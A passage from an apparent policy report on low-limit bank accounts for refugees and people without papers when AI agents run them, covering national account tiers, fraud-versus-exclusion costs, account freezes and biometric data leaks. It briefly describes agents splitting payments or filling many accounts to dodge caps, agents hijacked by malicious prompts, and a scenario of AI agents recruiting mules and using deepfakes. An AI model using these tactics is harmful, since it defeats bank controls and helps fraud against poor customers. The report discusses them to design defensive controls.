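Banco de México's *Circular 14/2011* (2011) created the four levels. The conversions use El Cronista's figure of about 51,000 pesos for 6,000 UDIs and an exchange rate of 17.38 pesos to the dollar from SCJN (2026), a digest of official notices from Mexico's Supreme Court.

The woman's wages use only about half of the Level 1 allowance. The 2011 scheme also let banks issue Level 1 cards without identifying the buyer. But banks must not let anyone spend the money through a mobile phone or other electronic device, and the card can't make transfers, so her agent couldn't run the account. She could withdraw cash and pay the landlord herself, and the agent could remind her when the rent was due.

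She needs at least a Level 2 account for an agent to make payments. One example is BBVA's *Libretón Básico Cuenta Digital*, which customers open in the bank's app. Its basic option takes deposits of up to 3,000 UDIs a month.

Banco de México's circular doesn't restrict any of the levels to citizens, but banks do turn non-citizens away. Reach Alliance's *Barreras culturales en la banca* (2026) reports that displaced people in Mexico are often rejected when they try to open an account, even if they present identity documents, and a higher cap doesn't help people who can't open one.

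Mexico is also adding a Level 2 Bis account for small businesses, which can take deposits of up to 15,000 UDIs (about 7,300 dollars) a month, including up to 3,000 UDIs in cash. According to the Asociación de Bancos de México's *Celebra ABM medidas anunciadas por Banco de México* (2026), people will be able to open one online with proof of address and an official ID, such as an INE card. Only Mexican citizens can get an INE card, so a self-employed refugee seamstress would need banks to accept something else. SCJN's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2026) reports that banks have 18 months from July 2026 to make the change.

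### Nigeria's tiers and Indonesia's delayed check

The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular to Banks and Other Financial Institutions* (2016) fixes Nigeria's limits in naira, which has since lost most of its value. The Tier 1 balance limit was worth about 1,000 dollars when the central bank set it and is now worth about 219.

Because of the limit on single deposits, the woman's employer would have to split her wages of 180 dollars into five payments. Splitting a sum to stay below a limit is a classic sign of money laundering, so an honest employer could make her account look suspicious.

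Tier 1 accounts used to be an option for people without ID. In 2026, according to TechCabal's *CBN mandates liveness checks and device limits to fight digital banking fraud* (2026), the central bank gave banks until July 1 to start checking that each new customer is physically present and validating their details against the database of bank verification numbers or national identity numbers. The account is now closed to anyone who appears in neither database, however small the sums, though foreigners who are legal residents can get a national identity number.

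One bank account in Indonesia requires full checks only when the customer collects her card, rather than when she reaches a set amount. This suits an agent, which can do the paperwork beforehand, and the bank sees the customer in person. But it only postpones the problem for a customer, citizen or not, whose documents the bank won't accept. Her agent should find out what she has to bring before she pays for the journey.

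### What changes when an agent runs the account

Limits for human customers work partly because splitting a large sum into many small payments is tedious. A person who wanted to move 2,000 dollars in 10-dollar payments would have to make 200 of them, but an agent could do it in minutes. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account from the payments company Ant International whose agents can pay each other as little as 0.000001 dollars. The woman's monthly wages could be split into 180 million payments of that size. A rule that ignores payments below a certain size is therefore useless unless the bank also adds them up.

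An agent can also run several accounts and fill each one to its cap. Ten of India's small accounts could together take in a million rupees a year without any of them exceeding its limit.

Monitoring systems add a further difficulty because they flag behaviour that would be strange in a human. An agent might pay the rent at three in the morning from a data centre, or retry a failed payment four times in a second. India's rules also require banks to watch for high turnover that is inconsistent with the size of the balance. If the woman spends her wages evenly, her monthly spending is twice her average balance of 90 dollars. If her agent pays everything it can on payday, leaving an average balance of 20 dollars, her spending is nine times her balance, although she has bought the same things.

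Device checks can also block legitimate use. Legit.ng's *CBN Rolls Out New Banking Rules* describes a Nigerian rule that allows a banking profile to be active on only one device at a time and requires new authentication when a customer switches phones. This is sensible protection against thieves, but if an agent used the profile on its operator's servers while the customer opened it on her phone, they could keep locking each other out, and the bank might think the account had been stolen.

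The agent should identify itself to the bank, and the bank should give it a separate way to connect. The bank can then compare each payment with the delegation credential instead of with human habits. Whatever the time of day, a 60-dollar payment to the landlord on the first of the month is normal, and an attempt to add a payee deserves attention. The agent shouldn't imitate a human, for example by pausing randomly between keystrokes, because it would look like fraud software if the bank noticed and would make real fraud harder to find.

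That comparison won't catch a criminal whose agents follow their instructions. To catch one, the bank has to look across accounts. Fifty small accounts all paying the same stranger are a reasonable warning sign, but fifty tenants paying the same landlord look similar, and so do families who share a phone. A member of staff should review the pattern before the bank freezes anyone's wages.

### Controls for agents

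The first control is a cap for each person rather than each account or agent. If her agents have spent x₁, x₂ and so on this month, and her cap is C, the bank should require

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ C

Setting up another agent then gains her nothing. A limit on the sum is easy to enforce within one bank but harder across several. India has a partial solution for a different limited account, which people open remotely with a one-time code and their Aadhaar number. The caps on balance and yearly deposits apply to all of a customer's deposit accounts together. The customer must also declare that she has no other account of this kind at another institution, and the bank marks her shared record so that other institutions don't use it to open one.

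This depends on a number that many people without papers don't have. A personhood credential could in principle replace that number. In the design described earlier, a customer has a different pseudonym at each service because the pseudonym is calculated using the service's name. If banks used the name of the small-account scheme instead, she would have the same pseudonym at all of them, and they could refuse her a second small account. But they could also link her accounts to one another, and the pseudonym wouldn't satisfy a law that requires her name.

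The second control is a limit on how often the agent can pay. If a hijacked agent can make r payments a day of at most a dollars each, and t days pass before she notices, the most she can lose is

r × a × t

or the whole balance, if that is less. With two payments a day of up to 15 dollars and three days before she notices, she could lose 90 dollars. Without any limits, an agent paying out a dollar a second would empty her account in three minutes. Ant says it covers all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction. That account is for businesses, but a guarantee like this would mean more to someone for whom 60 dollars is a month's rent.

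The third control is that she must confirm every new payee, by a route the agent can't use.

Some rules for ordinary payment apps could easily extend to agents. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Additional Functionalities for Instant Payment* (2026) requires banks to let customers opt out of instant payments and choose their own transaction limits, with extra authentication to protect those settings. A newly activated app can't move more than 20,000 naira, about 15 dollars, in its first 24 hours. A bank could apply the same limit to a newly authorised agent. The woman would then have to set up the agent a couple of days before her rent was due, because the rent is 60 dollars, about four times the limit.

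In Mexico, bank customers can set their own limit for digital transfers. Since January 1, 2026, banks have used past transactions to calculate a limit for anyone who hasn't set one. El Cronista warns that the automatic limit may be too low for an occasional large payment such as school fees. A new customer has no past transactions, so her agent should help her choose a limit on the first day.

### A tier for the woman

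The table shows how a bank might apply all this to the invented case. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence | Limits | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her registration card and a photograph from a branch visit | 250 dollars in per month; 250 balance; domestic only | Pay the landlord and the electricity company |
| 2 | The refugee agency confirms its record, and her face matches its photograph | 500 dollars in per month; 500 balance; domestic only | Also propose new payees for her to confirm |
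| 3 | A residence permit or another document that the law accepts for a full account | The bank's ordinary limits | Whatever she authorises |

A monthly deposit cap of 200 dollars would cover her wages but leave little room for other payments. If her landlord returned a 60-dollar rental deposit, she would receive 240 dollars that month, and the bank would have to reject one of the payments. A cap of 250 dollars would allow both.

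The balance cap is a problem if she saves. If she puts aside 20 dollars a month, she will have 80 dollars by her fifth payday, and her wages would take the balance to 260 dollars, which is over the cap. She should therefore try to reach Stage 2 within four months. Otherwise she would have to keep some of her savings at home, and CGAP's concern about accounts that people can open but barely use would apply to her.

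A year of regular wages and rent would be good evidence that the account isn't a mule account, and the bank could reasonably raise the Stage 1 limits on that evidence alone. But the payments don't verify her name, so they can't replace the agency's confirmation where the law requires one. In a country that doesn't let banks accept her card, she couldn't enter Stage 1.

### When the bank says no

Before rejecting someone, a bank should check whether a restricted account would solve the problem. If the refugee agency needs two weeks to answer, the bank could, where the law allows, accept deposits in the meantime and block withdrawals above a small amount. If the agent's behaviour is the problem, the bank can suspend the agent without closing the customer's account.

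In India, if monitoring leads a bank to suspect money laundering in a limited "small account", the bank must carry out the full identity check that the account was meant to avoid. Someone without papers could therefore lose the account over a false alarm that would only briefly inconvenience a customer with a passport.

The bank should therefore look for an innocent explanation quickly. The Central Bank of Nigeria (2026) requires institutions to keep a temporary watch-list of people linked to suspected fraud. A person may stay on it for at most 24 hours, during which someone must contact them and ask about the transaction. A one-day delay is inconvenient, but a tenant could lose her room if a freeze lasted several weeks.

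If the answer is still no, she needs a reason she can act on. "Verification failed" is useless. A better message would be, "The refugee agency has not confirmed your card. You can bring a letter from its office or ask us to look again." A bank that suspects a crime may not be allowed to explain its refusal fully, but it can still tell her how to complain, and it shouldn't invent a different reason.

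She should also be able to reach a person, partly because automated checks go wrong. But an agent can disrupt a human check too. On video identification calls in India, bank staff must reject an application if they notice anyone prompting the customer, so an agent that whispered a translation to her could get her application rejected. The bank should offer an interpreter, and the agent should ask for one before the call.

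Some rules already provide for a review. In Singapore, banks that offer limited accounts to higher-risk customers must document their risk assessments and have a clear review process for rejections and closures. In India, a bank must give a customer notice and a reasonable chance to be heard before it suspends her account for not supplying a tax number or the form that replaces it. An agent can draft a customer's appeal and collect the evidence. The decision should fall to a staff member who can overrule the software and was not involved in the first refusal.

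The bank should also notify the customer by a second route that she chose when she enrolled, because a message sent only to an agent it has just blocked won't help her. India requires banks to send at least three notices before a customer's details are due for an update and at least three reminders afterwards, including at least one letter in each set. A letter isn't much use to someone who moves often, so she might prefer a call to her employer or a message to collect at a branch. The bank should also tell her which payments the agent had scheduled, so that she can pay the rent in cash that month.

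Finally, she has to be able to get her money out. Holders of Mexico's Level 1 cards can recover their balance when the account ends by presenting the card, the purchase receipt, or the card number and PIN. In India, however, if a customer states in writing that she doesn't want to provide her tax number or the replacement form, the bank closes the account and pays what it owes her only after obtaining identification documents, so someone who has none could be unable to recover her money. A bank that accepts a registration card and a face check when it opens an account should accept them again when it pays out the balance.

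## Weighing fraud against exclusion

A bank that offers restricted accounts still has to decide how strict its entry check should be. Any check will sometimes accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or turn away a genuine person (a false rejection). Tightening the check usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Banks have some idea of what fraud costs them, but they rarely know how many honest people they turn away, because people who give up when asked for a passport usually don't complain.

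### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Some of the best evidence on exclusion comes from the Indian state of Jharkhand, which supplies subsidised grain through local dealers. In 2016 the state began requiring households to confirm their identity by fingerprint, checked against Aadhaar, before they could collect their grain. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the change, covering about 15 million people. A lottery decided which of 132 subdistricts would switch early and which later, and the researchers compared households in the two groups.

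The fingerprint check by itself had no measurable effect on leakage, the food that the government supplied but households never received. It raised households' costs of collecting food, including their time, by about 17%, partly because they made more wasted trips to the shop. The average household still got about as much food as before, but nearly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, and they lost about 10% of their benefits.

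The fingerprint check probably failed to reduce leakage because it addressed the wrong kind of fraud. It can stop a dealer from recording a sale to someone who never came, but not from handing a real customer four kilos of rice and recording five.

In mid-2017 the state also began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and reduced his next delivery by that amount. Leakage fell sharply. But many dealers no longer had the grain, presumably because they had already sold it elsewhere, and they passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. Genuine households bore roughly a fifth to a third of the reduction in supply. The state abandoned the policy after a few months. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because the policy was not randomised, so the researchers had to compare the same places before and after the change.

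Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the whole period. They conclude that corruption fell, but with substantial harm to these people. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Drèze and colleagues call this summary misleading and argue that one short-lived episode does not change a diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and his co-authors have defended their summary. The two sides disagree mostly about how much weight to give the 2017 policy, but both accept that the fingerprint check alone hurt some households without reducing leakage.

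Biometric checks don't always exclude people. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) describe an earlier trial they ran in Andhra Pradesh, across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The state paid pensions and public-works wages through biometric smartcards. Payments became faster and less corrupt. People did not lose access, probably in part because the state kept paying those who had no card yet. A bank could likewise keep another route open for customers who fail its usual check.

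### Selfie checks on people who have ID

Ration shops are very different from banking apps. The closest evidence for an app comes from the US General Services Administration, which tested commercial tools that compare a selfie with an identity card. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results for 3,991 people. Each participant used their own phone to photograph their card and their face for five systems, in random order. The researchers reviewed the attempts by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so nearly every rejection was a mistake.

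| System (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Groups outside the range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None |

Even the best system turned away about one genuine person in ten. If 2% of 10,000 applicants were fraudsters, Marmot would reject about 1,030 honest people, about five times the number of fraudsters who applied.

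A system with no flagged groups may still treat some people worse than others. Fatima and colleagues resampled their data to estimate how far a group's rejection rate could differ from the average by chance, and flagged only groups that differed by more than that. For Marmot the margin was 4.5 percentage points, so one group could be rejected 6% of the time and another 15% without either being flagged. Hedgehog had no flagged groups because it performed badly for all of them.

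The true rejection rates could be higher, because the results leave out people who dropped out, and these may have been the ones who struggled most with the technology. The rates could also be lower if a bank lets customers try again after a failure. The study doesn't report how many fraudulent attempts each system caught, so it can't show whether Hedgehog's many rejections made it any more secure.

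Everyone in the study had an identity card, so these rates don't include people whom an app turns away for not having one.

### What the fraud figures measure

Fraud is a serious problem, but official figures don't show what share of applicants are fraudsters. In the UK, companies report suspected fraud to a national database run by Cifas, a non-profit. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) counts more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record. Over 242,000 were identity fraud, in which a criminal uses someone else's details. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) adds 220,000 cases for the first half of 2026. To calculate a fraud rate from these counts, a bank would also need to know how many honest applications the companies received.

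Cifas also recorded over 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. The rise may be partly due to better reporting, since Cifas introduced a new category for mules in 2025. Its members filed over 22,000 mule cases that year. If Cifas counted them the same way in both years, about 14,000 of those were filed in the second half of 2025, so the number has hardly changed since then.

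A stricter identity check wouldn't stop most of these mules. Cifas classifies muling as misuse by the genuine account holder. In early 2026, 57% of cases involved people under 30. A student who lends his account to a criminal can pass a passport check and a face scan because he really is the customer. Closer monitoring after the account opens is more likely to catch him.

Synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details, are harder to count. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that "false identity" filings fell by 35% in the first half of the year, although intelligence pointed to growing concern about synthetic identities. Filings may have fallen because criminals are using fewer invented people or because banks are failing to notice them.

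In FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, one jurisdiction describes criminals who merged details from stolen documents with their own, opened bank accounts and got past face recognition. FATF also describes a scenario in which AI agents recruit mules, move millions of dollars a month through hundreds of the mules' accounts, and use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) whenever a bank asks for an identity check. FATF says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but does not specify which parts, and it gives no figures for how often any of this happens. FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* reports that 156 jurisdictions, 90% of those assessed, identify fraud as a major money-laundering risk, but this figure does not measure how many applicants are criminals.

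Some of FATF's warning signs would also fit the woman in the invented case, including withdrawals immediately after a deposit, several people using one device, and an IP address that doesn't match the customer's profile.

### Do criminals abuse low-limit accounts?

Direct evidence on this is scarce. Cases involving ordinary accounts at least give an idea of how much a cap would hinder a criminal.

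The Hitavada's *Mule account racket Rs 100 crore trail leads to global online fraud* (2026) reports that police in Nagpur, India, traced more than a billion rupees through 104 rented bank accounts, an average of about 9.6 million rupees per account (107,000 dollars at 90 rupees to the dollar). India's small accounts can each take in only 100,000 rupees a year, so the gang would have needed 10,000 of them to receive that much in a year, each opened by someone who signed in front of a bank officer.

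The sums can be much smaller. *Durg’s cybercrime underbelly 3,162 accounts flagged, funds held still unquantified* (Singh, 2026) reports that in Durg, another Indian district, cases involving 1,668 accounts included about 153.5 million rupees of disputed transactions. That averages roughly 92,000 rupees per account, which would fit under the small account's yearly deposit cap. But the holder can withdraw only 10,000 rupees a month, so a criminal would need more than nine months to get the money out, and a bank would have time to stop him.

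A cap on the balance alone would do much less. *Following the Fraud*, from the British security think tank RUSI, finds that stolen money sometimes stays in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes.

Thailand has chosen caps to protect young people, whom scammers recruit to open accounts. According to Thairath Online, the central bank planned to limit, by October 2026, daily transfers and payments for customers aged 12 to 18 to between 3,000 and 10,000 baht (about 90 to 300 dollars), depending on their age. The plan suggests that regulators expect limits to make accounts less useful to criminals, but it does not yet show that they do.

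### Thailand's account freezes

A light check at the start means relying more on later monitoring, which is also prone to error. In September 2025, Thai banks froze money belonging to street vendors and other ordinary customers while trying to recover the proceeds of scams.

The authorities had good reason to act. The Thai public lost nearly 98 billion baht (about $2.9 billion) to online fraud in a single year, according to The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams After Public Losses* (2025). Victims took more than 18 hours on average to notice, while scammers could move the money in three minutes. By the time someone reported a scam, the money might have passed through several accounts, so investigators traced it and held funds in every account it had reached.

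Many of those accounts belonged to people who had only made a sale. The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025) explains that scammers launder money by buying goods from ordinary vendors. Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025) describes an account that was frozen twice over a transfer of 860 baht, about 26 dollars. Officials said they were holding only the suspect amount, but the same article reports that some people lost access to their entire account.

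Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts in the week of September 7 to 11, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). It is not clear how many of the holders were innocent. Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on September 14 and released only 11. The Nation reports that most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money. But Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025) quotes a central bank official who blamed "verification limitations" for the low number of releases. A direct link also doesn't prove guilt, because a scammer could have used stolen money to buy lunch from an innocent vendor.

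The appeals process was particularly difficult for people without papers. More than 1,300 people asked a government centre to unblock their accounts, but only 300 supplied the required information, which included an ID card number. Someone who had opened an account with another document might have been unable to complete the request, even if the bank had accepted her proof of identity.

The freezes also affected people whose accounts still worked. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports that a satay vendor and a chicken rice shop refused bank transfers and that long queues formed at cash machines. The central bank later confirmed that fear of freezes had caused unusually large cash withdrawals in September 2025, but withdrawals were back to normal by October (Thairath Online, *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September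 2025*, 2026). In a survey by Suan Dusit Poll (2025), 38% of respondents were highly concerned that a bank might freeze their account without their knowledge, but 62% still trusted banks and government agencies to protect innocent people.

The authorities responded quickly, telling banks to release innocent customers' money within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of the previous three to seven days. They gave priority to small sums and to merchants. The crackdown continued, and Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026) reports the number of closures between October 2025 and June 2026 but not how many customers successfully appealed.

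India's figures give a slightly better idea of how often suspicion is misplaced. Police in Durg had received information from banks on 2,286 flagged accounts, and 618 (27%) turned out not to be tied to a criminal case. Some belonged to traders or to the people who had complained. Singh doesn't say that all 618 holders were innocent, so 27% is not a reliable error rate, but it is far too high for a bank to treat a flag as proof.

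The Reserve Bank of India has since proposed common rules for these holds, in September 2026. Banks would hold only the amount linked to fraud and give the customer 20 days to explain, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts* (2026) adds that a hold could last up to 60 days. Limiting the hold to the suspect amount would protect most customers, but someone whose whole month's wages were under suspicion could miss two rent payments before the hold ended.

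### Working out which check costs less

A simple formula can help a bank compare a strict check with a light one:

Cost = N[p × r × L + (1 − p)(1 − a) × X]

N is the number of applicants, and p is the share who are fraudsters. The check accepts a share r of the fraudsters and a share a of the genuine people. L is the average loss from a fraudster it accepts, and X is the average harm to a genuine person it refuses. The first term of the sum is the loss from fraud, and the second is the harm from exclusion.

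The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 2% are fraudsters, so there are 200 fraudsters and 9,800 genuine applicants. Each accepted fraudster causes a loss of 500 dollars, and each genuine applicant refused suffers 200 dollars of harm.

- A strict check accepts 5% of fraudsters and 60% of genuine people. It lets in 10 fraudsters, who cost 5,000 dollars, and refuses 3,920 genuine people, which costs 784,000 dollars. The total is 789,000 dollars.
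- A light check accepts 40% of fraudsters and 95% of genuine people. It lets in 80 fraudsters, who cost 40,000 dollars, and refuses 490 genuine people, which costs 98,000 dollars. The total is 138,000 dollars.

The light check lets in eight times as many fraudsters but costs far less overall, because there are 49 genuine applicants for every fraudster. The two checks would cost the same only if each accepted fraudster caused a loss of 9,800 dollars.

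But AI agents could change the result by submitting fraudulent applications in bulk. The table shows what happens if the share of fraudsters rises to 30%, and if the bank then lowers its account limits enough to halve the loss per fraudster.

| Share of fraudsters | Loss per accepted fraudster | Strict check | Light check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 dollars | 789,000 dollars | 138,000 dollars |
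| 30% | 500 dollars | 635,000 dollars | 670,000 dollars |
| 30% | 250 dollars | 597,500 dollars | 370,000 dollars |

When p is 30%, the strict check becomes slightly cheaper than the light one. The strict check's cost falls only because there are fewer genuine people to refuse. Lowering the account limit makes the light check much cheaper again. A bank facing a wave of automated applications should therefore consider a lower limit before demanding passports. It could also try to keep p down, for example by requiring proof that each applicant is a different person.

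The break-even point is easy to calculate in this example because moving from the strict check to the light one raises both acceptance rates by 35 percentage points. The two checks then cost the same when

p × L = (1 − p) × X

If 30% of applicants are fraudsters and each refusal does 200 dollars of harm, the light check is cheaper as long as each accepted fraudster costs less than about 467 dollars. For a real pair of checks, the bank would have to measure how often each one accepts genuine people and how often it accepts fraudsters. The American study of selfie checks measured only how often genuine people failed, so it would supply only half of the rates the formula needs.

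The formula also treats the share of fraudsters as fixed, but in practice fraudsters look for the easiest bank. If one bank adopts a light check and its competitors don't, its share of fraudsters could rise well above 2%. The bank should watch for this in the first few months and keep new accounts' limits low until it knows whether the share has risen.

### Who pays for each mistake

The bank bears some of the cost of fraud, but the people it refuses bear nearly all the cost of exclusion. A bank that ignores X compares only the fraud losses. At 2% fraud, these are 5,000 dollars with the strict check and 40,000 dollars with the light one, so the bank chooses the strict check.

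Income from the extra customers doesn't change this. If each of the 3,430 additional genuine people the light check brings in earns the bank 2.70 dollars a year, as in the earlier estimate for the woman's account, they add about 9,300 dollars, much less than the extra 35,000 dollars of fraud. The bank's choice is reasonable for the bank, but it leaves everyone combined 651,000 dollars worse off.

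On these figures, a government could change the bank's choice with a one-off payment of about 7.50 dollars for each genuine customer, which would make the light check worthwhile in the first year. A regulator could also require banks to report how many applicants they refuse and how many of those later prove who they are.

Banks don't always bear the cost of fraud. When a mule account receives stolen money, the victim is often another bank's customer. Since October 2024, when a customer in the UK is tricked into sending a bank transfer, the receiving bank has normally had to pay half of the reimbursement. This gives banks a good reason to look for mules, but it could also make them more reluctant to accept anyone with unusual papers, unless they also face some cost for wrongly refusing people.

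### Can anyone put a price on exclusion?

The 200 dollars of harm in the example is little more than one month of the woman's wages. If a refusal forced her to rent someone else's account for 30% of her earnings, she would pay 648 dollars in a year. A refusal could also leave her dependent on a relative who threatens her, or unable to receive wages at all, and those harms are hard to measure in dollars.

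Asking people what they would pay to avoid a refusal would understate the harm of excluding poor people, because someone who earns 180 dollars a month can't offer much.

A bank often doesn't need an exact dollar figure for the harm of wrongly refusing someone. If 2% of applicants are fraudsters and each causes a loss of 500 dollars, the light check is better when a wrongful refusal does more than about 10 dollars of harm. Almost any plausible estimate is higher than that. If 30% are fraudsters, the threshold rises to about 214 dollars, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the harm exceeds it. A bank in that position could instead set a minimum, such as accepting at least 90% of genuine applicants, and choose the check that stops the most fraud while meeting it. It should apply the minimum separately to people without state documents, because otherwise it could reach 90% while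 refusing all of them.

Average fraud losses likewise don't show how much a loss harms each victim. Losing 500 dollars might only annoy a wealthy customer, but it is nearly three months' wages for the woman. Scammers steal from poor people too, and they could use a lightly checked account to receive money taken from someone in her position.

Suppose the bank counts each dollar stolen as three because most of the victims are poor. At 2% fraud, the light check still costs much less. At 30%, it is better only if each accepted fraudster steals less than about $156. A cap low enough to guarantee that would also block the woman's $180 monthly wages.

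In that case, the bank would do better to reduce the number of fraudsters than to keep lowering the cap. If requiring a photograph at a branch cut their share to 10%, the light check would remain better for losses of up to 600 dollars per fraudster, even with stolen money counted three times. The woman would have to pay to travel to the branch, but she could then receive her full wages.

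## Protecting people from the records that checks create

Requiring a photograph at a branch would reduce fraud, but the bank would then hold a stateless woman's photograph, address and employer's name. For most customers, the main danger of a leak is that a criminal will use their details, but the same kind of record could help immigration officers find a person without legal status, or help a government find a refugee who fled from it.

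### Rohingya records sent to Myanmar

In 2018 UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees. They collected family details, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Bangladesh then issued Smart Cards, which refugees needed to get food, healthcare and other aid.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh gave Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return. From 2019 the lists included data that UNHCR had helped to collect. Myanmar reportedly agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

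Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration. All but one said UNHCR staff told them to register for the card and did not mention sharing data with Myanmar. One of them later noticed that staff had ticked "yes" to sharing on his receipt without asking him. The receipt was only in English, which three of the 24 could read. The one man staff did ask said he agreed because he feared losing the card. Twenty-one refugees hid in other camps after learning that Myanmar had cleared them for return, although Bangladesh had not forced anyone back by the time of the report.

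UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) gave a very different account. It said staff asked about Myanmar separately, counselled refugees in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. Families who refused still received the same aid.

Twenty-four interviews can't show how many of the roughly 880,000 refugees misunderstood. But UNHCR did not tell Human Rights Watch how many had refused, and its staff acknowledged that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them. Better encryption would not have helped, because one government gave the data to another.

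More Bangladeshi agencies are due to get access to refugees' details through a new government database. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists the foreign ministry, the passport office, the Election Commission and the telecoms regulator among them. One benefit is that the government plans to let refugees buy SIM cards legally. UNHCR reports assurances from Bangladesh that it will not pass the data to Myanmar.

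Linking the databases has already caused trouble for some Bangladeshi citizens. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* describes a 21-year-old whose father had registered the family as refugees to get aid. When the son applied for a passport, his fingerprints matched the refugee database and the passport office turned him away. Officials have about 1,000 applications from people who want their names removed. As in Kenya, fingerprints that people gave to get food later counted against their claims to citizenship.

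### Biometric systems in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they gained control of systems holding personal data on soldiers, judges and other Afghans. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* examined six of these systems. The amount of data the Taliban could read seems to have varied between them.

The US military's handheld scanners could each store several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for. The Taliban reportedly captured some of the scanners. A former commander told Human Rights Watch that Taliban members detained him for 12 days, scanned his fingerprints and irises with one, and threatened to kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. The scanner found no match. However, Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases* cites an MIT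 Technology Review investigation that found the scanners gave only limited access to the data, because most of it was on secure remote servers.

The payroll system for the army and police was a greater concern in the investigation. A former official told a journalist that the Taliban could use it. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the US had removed the servers.

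This payroll system also held the names and addresses of two character witnesses who had vouched for each recruit. Vouching for people without papers creates similar records, so an agent should warn a teacher or employer who vouches for someone that the identity service will store their name too.

Even a plain list of names can be dangerous. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence leaked the names of over 18,000 Afghans who had worked for British forces, along with some of their relatives. The EU asylum agency's *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces* cites research by the charity Refugee Legal Support on 350 people affected by the leak, 21 of whom said it had led to the killing of a family member. Relatives often can't know why someone was killed, and in July 2025 the British defence secretary had no information that anyone had died because of the leak.

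### US banks and immigration enforcement

In the United States, the Treasury took two steps in June 2026 that could make bank records more dangerous for people without legal status.

On June 5 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and three other agencies issued the advisory called for by Executive Order 14406. FinCEN (2026) lists 18 warning signs of schemes to employ people unlawfully. One is a customer in an industry such as construction or domestic service who opens an account with an ITIN and uses the account for little except sending money abroad. FinCEN asks banks to mark related suspicious activity reports with a special term, and encourages them to report employers to the immigration enforcement agency, ICE. It also states that no single warning sign establishes wrongdoing.

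On June 12 FinCEN updated its guidance on a programme that lets banks share information with one another about suspected crimes. The guidance confirms that banks can share suspicions of fraud, including in real time. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, the update clarifies existing law without changing it.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury did not mention immigration when it announced the guidance. But ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) reports that banks' reasons for sharing information now include signs historically tied to immigration status, such as an ITIN. The advisory helps explain the connection. It treats an ITIN as a possible warning sign of payroll fraud, and banks may share suspicions of fraud.

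Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers". Nicholas Anthony of the libertarian Cato Institute replied that the administration was trying to get as close to asking that as possible.

Banks still have reasons to be careful. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Attack on Immigrant Banking and Credit* (2026) points out that the advisory is not binding, that many people with ITINs are in the country legally, and that treating all ITIN holders as suspects may break anti-discrimination laws. A former bank regulator quoted in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* warns that no court has tested whether the law protects banks that share information about fraud.

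An agent could also draw attention to its principal by accident. The Treasury's examples of information that banks can share include logins from distant places and large transfers to new payees. An agent that runs on servers in another state and pays a deposit to a new landlord could match both.

### What the agent's operator knows

The company that operates an agent may hold much more information about a person than a bank does, since a bank's file mostly contains what the bank asked for. The woman in the invented case might explain in a chat why she has no passport, upload her registration card and ask which banks accept it. A screenshot the agent takes to find the "next" button on a bank's website may also capture her balance and address. Location data could show where she works and sleeps.

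Afghans faced a similar problem in 2021. The journalist Chandran reported that they feared the Taliban would trace them through their own digital histories as well as official databases.

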